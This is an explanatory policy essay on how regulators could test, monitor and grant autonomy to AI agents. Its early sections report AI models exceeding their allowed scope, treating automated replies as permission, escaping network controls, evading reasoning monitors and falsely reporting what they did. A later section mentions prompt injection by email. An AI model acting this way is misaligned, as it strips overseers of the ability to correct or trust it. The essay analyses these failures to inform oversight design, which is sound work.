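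OpenAI's September guidelines on training propose that developers track whether models recognise tests and that they set "blocking thresholds", according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. A regulator could use such a threshold to decide whether a set of tests counts as evidence. However, recognition is hard to measure. If a model's written reasoning mentions a test in 20% of runs this month and 2% next month, the model may be recognising fewer tests, or it may only be mentioning them less.

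Observing a system in real use avoids the problem of the system recognizing that it is being tested, but puts the people involved at some risk. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company let staff use a model built for long tasks, new kinds of failure appeared that its pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. This improved its testing for those failures, though a different kind of task might have exposed others.

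### Out-of-scope actions by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside the scope of its simulated tests more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. When AISI changed the instructions to limit the test explicitly to certain local systems, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

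The zero for GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence than it looks. The other two percentages are consistent with 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. If AISI did make 48 runs per model, GPT-5.5's true attack rate could still be as high as about 6%, so it might be no better than Sol. The gap between Astra and Sol would be much too large to attribute to chance.

But OpenAI's own test ranked those two models in the opposite order. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's figures.

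| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an attack outside the scope, in simulation | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 0% | 48% |

Both results can be correct, because the two tests put the models in different situations. A law that banned any model with an out-of-scope rate above 10% would ban only Astra if it used AISI's test and only Sol if it used OpenAI's. The choice of test would matter more than whether the threshold was 10% or, for example, 20%. A developer that could choose the test would have a reason to pick the one its model passes.

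According to Help Net Security, Astra would frequently request permission first, but only a canned message answered, which left the decision to the model. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. Astra might therefore have been easier to control than Sol, despite its higher attack rate, if an attentive person had been there to refuse. Asking made little difference without one. The 29.2% figure is most relevant to agents that run overnight and receive standard replies, which is how many companies would like to use them.

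AISI's July incident is harder to explain as a model playing along with a simulation, because the agents reached real systems. AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in ten of 122 runs. Two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs, and the other 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was involved in 43 runs. The programmer Simon Willison found this unsurprising, since AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the classifiers. His point is fair when judging the risk from ordinary products, which keep those safeguards. A regulator still needs to know what a model does without them, because they can fail, and what it does with them, to judge the product people use.

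IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that an OpenAI research model got limited internet access on 20 September 2026 despite the company's network controls, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, also from 2026, reports that models of this class could evade monitors of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions.

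### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave the *Wall Street Journal* two reasons, which Mowshowitz quotes. The model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, in that it didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also did worse on "scope authorization", meaning that it would continue a task without asking the user and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even if this might be unsafe.

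Both faults make a system harder to control. If an agent falsely reports what it did, the user has no reason to correct the agent, and if it never asks permission, the user has no chance to refuse. Neither fault requires the model to resist a stop command, so the model could have passed a test of the off-switch alone.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as a normal part of business, saying the model wouldn't have been good for users. The decision is good evidence that a developer's own tests can stop a release, but it is weaker support for leaving the decision to developers, because no law required OpenAI to act on the results. Jain also described the faults as a decline from GPT-6 Astra. A company that only checks whether a new model is worse than the last one will accept whatever faults the last one had, whereas lawmakers setting a threshold would have to decide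 how much deception is too much.

### A score for "governability"

Ideally, a regulator would have a single number for controllability that didn't depend on how a model behaves in a staged scenario. *Structural Rigidity and the 57-Token Predictive Window* (Ruddell, 2026) proposes one based on a model's internal activity. The number is a ratio of how sharply the model's internal state changes direction when instructions push it towards a wrong answer to how sharply it changes when the model gives a right one. A high ratio means the model shows signs of strain before the error, which would give a monitor time to intervene.

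Ruddell tested seven models and found one "governable" configuration, Phi-3-mini, a small model with a ratio of 19.5. A much larger Llama model scored 0.68, meaning the wrong answers caused less strain than the right ones. He suggests that a deployment standard could require a ratio above some threshold and uses 5.0 as an illustration, but he says nobody has statistically validated the figure.

Little other evidence supports it. On arithmetic problems, in one configuration, Phi-3-mini's warning came 57 tokens, or about 1.9 seconds, before the wrong answer. For invented facts, Ruddell found no warning signal in any of 72 test conditions. The score also doesn't indicate whether an agent stays in scope or obeys a stop command. Even where the warning exists, a switch that takes up to 35 seconds would usually be too slow to act on it.

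### Formal guarantees

No number of clean trials can prove that a failure is impossible, which is why some researchers want mathematical proofs, as in the Future of Life Institute's tier 3. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a general method in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
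- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a proven limit on the probability of harm, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

For the claims agent, the specification might be that no payment above €500 goes out without a handler's digital signature. The world model would describe the payment system, including every way of sending money. The verifier would have to show that no sequence of actions by the agent leads to an unsigned payment above €500.

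Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro go further in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), arguing that proof is the only route to controllable artificial general intelligence. A proof can be extremely hard to find but simple to check, so they propose that a powerful AI system that nobody trusts could search for the proof, and a short program that people understand could check it. Hardware could be built to run only code that comes with a valid proof. The Institute's hope of having AI rewrite neural networks as provable programs draws on the same paper.

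There is a well-known mathematical argument against guarantees of this kind. Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues made it in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), using Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose somebody has a perfect checker, which can tell for any program whether running it will harm people.
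2. Take any harmless program T, and write a new one that first runs T and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people only if T finishes, so the checker's verdict on it also reveals whether T finishes.
4. The checker could therefore answer Turing's question for every T. Since no program can do that, the perfect checker can't exist.

Turing's result rules out a universal checker, but not proofs about particular systems. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will finish, but one that adds two numbers and stops clearly will. A regulator doesn't need a verdict on every possible program, because it can require each developer to supply a proof and refuse any system without one. This requirement is consistent with Turing's result, though it would exclude some safe systems whose developers couldn't find a proof, which would hurt those developers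 commercially.

The more serious objection is that nobody can fully specify the physical world. A proof about the claims agent's payments holds only if the world model includes every way of sending money. If an employee later connects the agent to a second bank account, the proof is still mathematically valid but no longer applies to the insurer's system. Designers can reduce this risk by making cautious assumptions and having the system stop when its observations don't fit the model, but they still have to anticipate which observations matter.

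Specifying harm is harder still. "Never delay urgent surgery" would need a mathematical definition of urgency that covers smudged referrals and patients who understate their pain. Proving that a system never resists being turned off, as Tier 3 requires, would likewise need a definition of resistance. If an agent tells an engineer that a shutdown will delay fifty operations, it may be giving useful information or trying to talk the engineer out of the shutdown, and the definition would have to distinguish the two.

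Formal proof is much more promising for the software around a model than for the model's behaviour in the world. Engineers could realistically try to prove that a payment gateway rejects unsigned transfers, or that a service like Control Room never grants permission to a stopped task. A legislature could demand such proofs without waiting for anyone to verify a large neural network. However, the proofs would not cover what the agent does with the permissions it has.

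### Safety cases and who judges them

A safety case can combine proofs, test results and expert judgement. The UN's regulation on automated driving already relies on a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as still "nascent". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI developers, who should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

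The main advantage of an argument is that it can require far fewer trials than the 3/n rule. Suppose three layers keep an agent within its scope: its training, a monitor and a sandbox (a closed computing environment). About 300 trials of each layer without a failure would support a failure rate below 1 in 100 for that layer. If the layers fail independently, all three would fail together less than about once in a million trials (100 × 100 × 100). Showing that directly would take about three million trials, instead of 900.

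Nuclear engineers reason in a similar way. The Future of Life Institute points to US nuclear plants, whose operators must submit a study quantifying the yearly risk of a meltdown. Engineers can estimate this risk without waiting for meltdowns by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. But no pump or valve fails deliberately, while a model that has learned to hide its reasoning from the monitor might also behave well in tests of its training and look for a gap in the sandbox. In the worst case, the three layers of monitoring, training and sandboxing would then offer little more protection than one.

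OpenAI proposed using safety cases during training, well before a model is ready to deploy. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only frontier training with reinforcement learning, not later use of a model inside or outside the company.

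Requiring the argument this early is reasonable because two of the year's best-known escapes began in a test or training run, before any customer had the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company has since introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to outside customers. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox, so that it can find gaps before a model in training does.

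Under the September guidelines, several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the safety case seriously, but they all work for the company that wants the model. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management.

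OpenAI's other arrangements also leave the final decision inside the company. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The American guidance on control incidents advises developers to work with independent auditors, but it is voluntary and leaves the decision to start or resume a run with senior leadership. By contrast, the authority that reads a car's safety case can refuse to approve the car.

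Outsiders have started to examine some of the evidence. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, namely Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Apollo's part resembles a small safety case. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that it will assess:

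- Training didn't give the models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
- The models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The claims depend on one another. If the fourth and last claim is false, an attempt could have gone unnoticed during internal use, and a model could have recognised the tests without anyone finding out. That claim therefore deserves the most scrutiny, especially because OpenAI has already found that its monitors can miss things under adversarial conditions.

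Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can tell readers when OpenAI refuses. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's earlier pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements, as described, also don't let an assessor stop a training run.

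On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a version of this for the whole industry. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building models beyond agreed thresholds, and the first threshold should focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Like Google DeepMind's levels for control, this comes close to a controllability threshold.

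OpenAI would use a model's perplexity, together with other evaluations, to decide when the model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower values are better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much better at long tasks, and perhaps harder to monitor, without moving it closer to the threshold. Outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published because they come from its internal code. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

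## Staged approval: how permission to act alone is granted and withdrawn

A regulator can require supervision of a system at first, then give it more permission to act alone as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with AI prescriptions, and California does it with driverless cars. Their schemes resemble the staged policies that AI developers write for themselves, except that a public authority can refuse the next stage.

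For the insurer's claims agent, a full sequence might look like this:

1. A handler checks every draft, as in version (a), and records each mistake.
2. The agent has to meet a pass mark that the regulator set beforehand, such as at most one wrong refusal per 200 claims over 3,000 claims.
3. The agent settles claims up to €500 alone, as in version (b).
4. The regulator raises the limit and eventually removes it, which produces version (c).
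5. The agent goes back to the first step if an audit finds too many wrong refusals, or a single wrong refusal of urgent surgery.

Each step up in autonomy also leaves the insurer, and therefore the regulator, with less evidence of the system's current mistakes. When a handler reads every draft, the insurer finds out about most mistakes. Once the agent decides alone, the insurer sees only the claims it samples and the ones people complain about.

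### The first autonomous eye test

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get the recommended eye exams. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that screens for this damage in a family doctor's office. It was the first AI the agency had allowed to make a diagnosis in any field of medicine without a clinician also interpreting the images.

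A staff member with four hours of training takes two photographs of each eye. The software checks the quality of the photographs and reports within seconds whether the patient has more than mild disease. A patient who tests positive goes to an eye specialist, who catches false alarms. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer accepts liability by contract, which is unusual.

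The evidence came from a trial at ten primary care offices in 2017. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) compared the system's results with those of a specialist reading centre, whose readers worked from better photographs and didn't know the system's results. The manufacturer paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the company away from it until the trial ended.

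The trial enrolled 900 people, and the researchers could fully analyse 819 of them. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

| Measure | Preset target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

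The system passed, but the sensitivity target is less strict than it looks. The estimated sensitivity is above the 85% target, but the confidence interval extends down to 81.8%, so the true figure could be below the target. The formal statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity under 75% and a specificity under 77.5%, and the system exceeded both comfortably. A law that required "at least 85%" would have to specify whether it meant the estimate or the lower end of the interval, because this system would meet the requirement only if it applied to the estimate.

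Whether 75% is good enough depends on what patients would get otherwise. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists found 33% to 73% of cases by the same standard. The system missed 25 of the 198 people with more than mild disease, but only one of the 38 whose photographs showed a threat to their sight.

The trial also shows why a regulator should want evidence from the place where people will use the system. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. In the clinics, sensitivity was about ten percentage points lower because beginners took the photographs and the reading centre saw more of the retina than the software did.

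The authorisation covers only adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease. The system wasn't designed to look for glaucoma, and in the trial it didn't flag six of the eleven people who had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma. A patient could easily take a negative result to mean that their eyes are healthy.

The trial served as IDx-DR's supervised stage, since experts checked every patient. Clinics could then use the system on its own, without an intermediate period of limited independence.

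### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah spread approval over several stages. In January 2026 it began a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. State and federal laws don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

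The software checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. It has to pass complicated cases to a doctor, and a patient or pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any time.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). In October the state approved a similar pilot with Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne creams and gels. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) gives Nolla's pass mark, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the number of patients at each stage.

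| Stage | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors review every case before the pharmacy gets it | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Doctors review a monthly sample | 5–10% of renewals | At least 10% of prescriptions |
| Pass mark for moving up | Benchmarks without numbers | 95% agreement with doctors, and no missed "hard stop" |

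A hard stop is a case in which the patient shouldn't get the drug at all. Doctronic's agreement lists similar measures, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but not the score the software needs.

News reports have described Doctronic's first stage differently. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would mean 2,250 reviews across the nine classes in the agreement's drug list. Under the agreement's wording, most of the first 250 patients could be taking blood pressure tablets. If only four of them took blood thinners, doctors would have learned very little about a class in which a wrong renewal can cause serious bleeding.

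### What five months of reviews showed

In May, Utah published results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%.

A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two doctors thought 97% of the recommended renewals were appropriate. Neither doctor would have approved the remaining 22 or so of the 720 on the information the software had gathered.

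If Doctronic had to meet Nolla's 95% pass mark, it would fail on the first doctor's verdict but pass on the more generous count. Both counts are defensible, since doctors also disagree with each other. But the choice between them would determine whether patients get their medicine without a doctor's approval, so the state should make it before seeing the results.

The Utah figures are weaker evidence than the eye trial's because the doctors in these reviews work for Doctronic and were judging a recommendation they had been shown. The eye trial's readers worked independently, without seeing an answer that could influence them. Utah has started an independent review.

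Doctors thought the software was too cautious in 31% of the cases it referred to them. In its data sheet, the state calls overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome", according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. An unnecessary referral takes up some of a patient's time, but a wrong renewal can injure them.

An earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers roughly the first three months of the pilot. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated the disagreements it had analysed as at most a minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate attempts to trick it. The state did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefits patients.

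The software was still in the first stage about seven months into the pilot. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) described a doctor approving every recommendation. The results so far therefore concern the software's advice, and can't show what happens when a mistake reaches the pharmacy without a doctor reviewing it first.

### Rare errors and small samples

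Nolla's second condition, no missed hard stops, is a weak test if few of the patients should be refused the drug. Suppose three of the first 100 shouldn't get it. An app that misses 30% of hard stops would still catch all three about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). A regulator could get much better evidence by also testing the app on invented patients who should be refused.

Sampling can also miss rare dangerous errors. Suppose Doctronic reaches the last stage and renews 10,000 prescriptions a month, ten of them dangerously. A 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 10% sample has about a 65% chance. The doctor reviewing the sample would then have to recognise the mistake. Random sampling works well for detecting a general decline in quality, but doctors are more likely to catch rare dangerous errors if they also review renewals of the riskiest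 drugs and every complaint.

### How Utah can withdraw permission

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires clinical judgement and that, without it, patients may stay on outdated treatment for years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

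The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), on the grounds that a doctor still reviewed every renewal. That is a good answer for the first stage, but it doesn't address the board's objection to the later stages, when the software would renew prescriptions before a doctor saw them or without a doctor ever seeing them.

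The state can change or cancel the pilot, and the agreement lets either party end it at any time for any reason. The state can also make smaller changes, as it did when it removed two drugs from Doctronic's list. But under the agreement's three-stage plan, no result automatically sends the software back a stage. An official would have to decide to do that against the company's wishes, possibly while thousands of patients were relying on the service.

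Returning to an earlier stage also requires staff. If doctors spend five minutes on each of 10,000 renewals a month, they need about 833 hours, or roughly five doctors working full time. A company that has let its reviewers go can't return to the first stage immediately. Utah could require a company to keep enough doctors on call as a condition of advancing to a later stage.

The board got a larger role in the next round. Nolla met with it before the state approved the acne pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

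### Assistive, augmentative and autonomous

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, classifies medical AI by the work the machine does. It put its categories in an appendix to the codes that American doctors use for billing:

- Assistive software detects something relevant, such as a suspicious spot on a scan, but doesn't analyse it.
- Augmentative software analyses or measures, for example by calculating how much blood the heart pumps, and a doctor interprets the result.
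- Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a doctor taking part at the time.

The autonomous category has three levels. At level I, the software offers a diagnosis or treatment option, and a doctor has to act before anything happens. At level II, it starts the process but alerts a doctor, who can override it. At level III, it goes ahead unless a doctor takes the initiative to object.

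Doctronic's software probably belongs at level I in its first stage, because a doctor must release each renewal. In its second stage, the pharmacy gets the renewal before the doctor reviews it, which is closer to level III. The pilot therefore more or less skips level II. An intermediate stage could hold each renewal for 24 hours and then send it unless a doctor objected. The delay would hardly affect people with a week of tablets left.

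The categories classify services for payment and don't permit or forbid anything. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, opposes letting AI practise medicine alone. HealthDay reports that he told the *Los Angeles Times* such systems would have to meet very high standards and that he doubted they could.

### California's permits and the suspension of Cruise

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for three stages of putting self-driving cars on the road. A company first tests its cars with a trained driver aboard. It then tests them without a driver, which requires a communication link to a remote operator and a plan for dealing with the police. The third permit, for deployment, lets it offer the cars to the public. Charging passengers for rides also requires permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

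A permit applies only in the places and conditions that make up its operating domain. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, got its first deployment permit in 2021. It covered parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour, and excluded heavy fog and heavy rain. The department could therefore let the company operate at more hours, on more streets or in worse weather without issuing a new kind of permit.

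The department's April 2025 draft rules added minimum distances. An ordinary car would need 50,000 test miles before moving up a stage, and a heavy truck would need 500,000. These minimums are useful entry conditions but prove little about safety. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without a serious crash only show that such crashes happen less than about once in 17,000 miles. At that rate, someone who drove 12,000 miles a year would have a serious crash about every 17 months. The regulator also has to look at how often a driver had to take over and where the cars drove, because a company could complete most of the distance on quiet roads.

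California withdrew permission from Cruise in two steps in 2023. On 10 August the Public Utilities Commission allowed the company to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is the standard fallback for an automated car, but here the car should have stayed where it was. An approval scheme that checks only whether the fallback worked as designed would have missed the danger.

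The department suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October, with immediate effect and no fixed end date. It found that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, the company had first shown it video only up to the car's initial stop. Cruise disputed this. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver aboard, so the suspension returned it to the first stage. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had returned to driverless service in California.

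The case shows that a regulator can withdraw a permission quickly if the earlier stage still exists and the company can take its cars off the road. The withdrawal took three weeks, though, largely because the department depended on the company for evidence.

### When an approved system changes

Approval applies to the version of a system that was tested. For the eye trial, an outside firm locked the software, so the results apply to one version. Doctronic's founders, by contrast, told Fierce Healthcare that they could "tune the system" to approve more renewals and hoped to add injectable drugs. If the company makes the software less cautious after the reviews of the first 250 patients, those reviews will be evidence only about the earlier version.

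The agreement partly guards against this. The software can't renew drugs outside the approved list, and the director of the state's AI office must approve any changes to the proposal in writing. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford still warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a product after approval and the changes get less scrutiny than the original did.

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change, after a system goes on the market, that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. A customer who makes such a modification takes on the provider's duties.

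Suppose an employer buys a recruitment agent that ranks applicants, then gives it permission to send rejections without asking. The purpose is still recruitment, but if the provider's assessment relied on a recruiter reading the ranking first, the new permission undermines the human oversight that the Act requires, so it is probably a substantial modification. The same kind of change to the insurer's claims agent triggers no new assessment, because that agent isn't on the high-risk list.

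Providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale can avoid repeated assessments by planning and documenting changes in the initial one. Those changes then don't count as substantial modifications.

American law has a more detailed version for medical devices. Since late 2022, manufacturers have been able to ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. Under the agency's guidance, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop and test them, and assess their risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new review.

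The eye test shows what a larger change can involve. Its manufacturer later paired an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per eye instead of two. The images have less contrast and show less of the retina. As *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes, the company ran a new study at eight primary care sites in 2023, with endpoints registered in advance and input from the FDA. The software's medical purpose hadn't changed, but the earlier trial couldn't show how well it would work with poorer images.

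### A new tool can change an agent's class overnight

An AI agent's abilities can change greatly without any new software. Suppose a hospital's agent reads patient records and drafts letters, which a secretary sends. If an administrator then connects the agent to the e-mail system, the same model can send a patient's records to a stranger, perhaps because an incoming message contained hidden instructions to do so.

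An agent that can both read private records and send e-mail could leak those records, while an agent with only one of these permissions could not. A regulator that approved each tool separately would miss this risk. With 20 tools, there are 190 pairs to consider, as well as larger combinations.

An agent's legal class can change just as quickly. When the insurer connects its drafting agent to the payment system and removes the handler, the agent's decisions come under the UK's rules on automated decisions the same day, even though its developer has done nothing. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would need renewal when the developer adds such a tool. For this rule to work, the software that grants permissions should block a new tool until someone has recorded the approval, because a hurried administrator may not think to ask a regulator.

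### What transfers to general-purpose agents

The eye test checks for one disease, using one kind of image and one pair of pass marks, while an agent that writes code, books travel and answers customers has none of these limits. Even for diabetic eye disease alone, each product needs its own evidence. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three separate studies of a competing test, with more than 1,200 patients in total. If an office agent had 50 kinds of task and each needed a 900-case trial, its developer would have to run 45,000 cases, and many tasks have no equivalent of a reading centre to supply the right answers.

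One way around this is to approve an agent for one task at a time. A company could let its agent issue refunds of up to €50 on its own after 1,000 supervised refunds, but still require approval for every other action. This loses some of the appeal of a general agent, but most businesses probably have a few frequent tasks that would be worth the effort.

For everything else, a regulator could base the stages on what the agent is permitted to do. An agent might start with read-only access, then make changes that people can undo, and only later make irreversible ones. Nobody would need to list every task in advance. The standard for moving to the next stage would be harder to set, because an agent that has edited 1,000 documents without damage hasn't shown that it can safely delete a database.

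Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, wants a licensing framework for medical AI, according to TechTarget. A licence is appealing for general systems because it covers a whole profession. A doctor's examination tests only a small part of medicine, and we trust the doctor with much of the rest because human skills tend to go together. This is less true of AI agents. An agent may solve a difficult programming problem and then misread a simple instruction, so passing an examination would justify less trust in an agent than in a doctor. Residency, in which new doctors work for years under gradually loosening supervision, transfers better to AI.

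Early stages can also limit how many people one mistake affects. Every copy of an agent runs the same model, so a fault in an update can reach all customers at once, whereas two doctors rarely start making the same mistake at the same time. A developer could release a new version to 1% of customers, require approval for its actions, and expand the release only after checking the logs.

Permission to act alone would be harder to withdraw from a general-purpose agent than it was from Cruise, which had a few hundred cars in a handful of cities. A developer that hosts the agent can restore approval steps for every customer from its own servers, but it can't do that for a model that customers have downloaded. Records of the agent's work may also be spread across thousands of customers, whereas California's regulator could ask one company for a video. A permit for a general-purpose agent should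 therefore require customers to keep these records and let the regulator obtain them directly, so that it doesn't have to rely on the developer's account of an incident.
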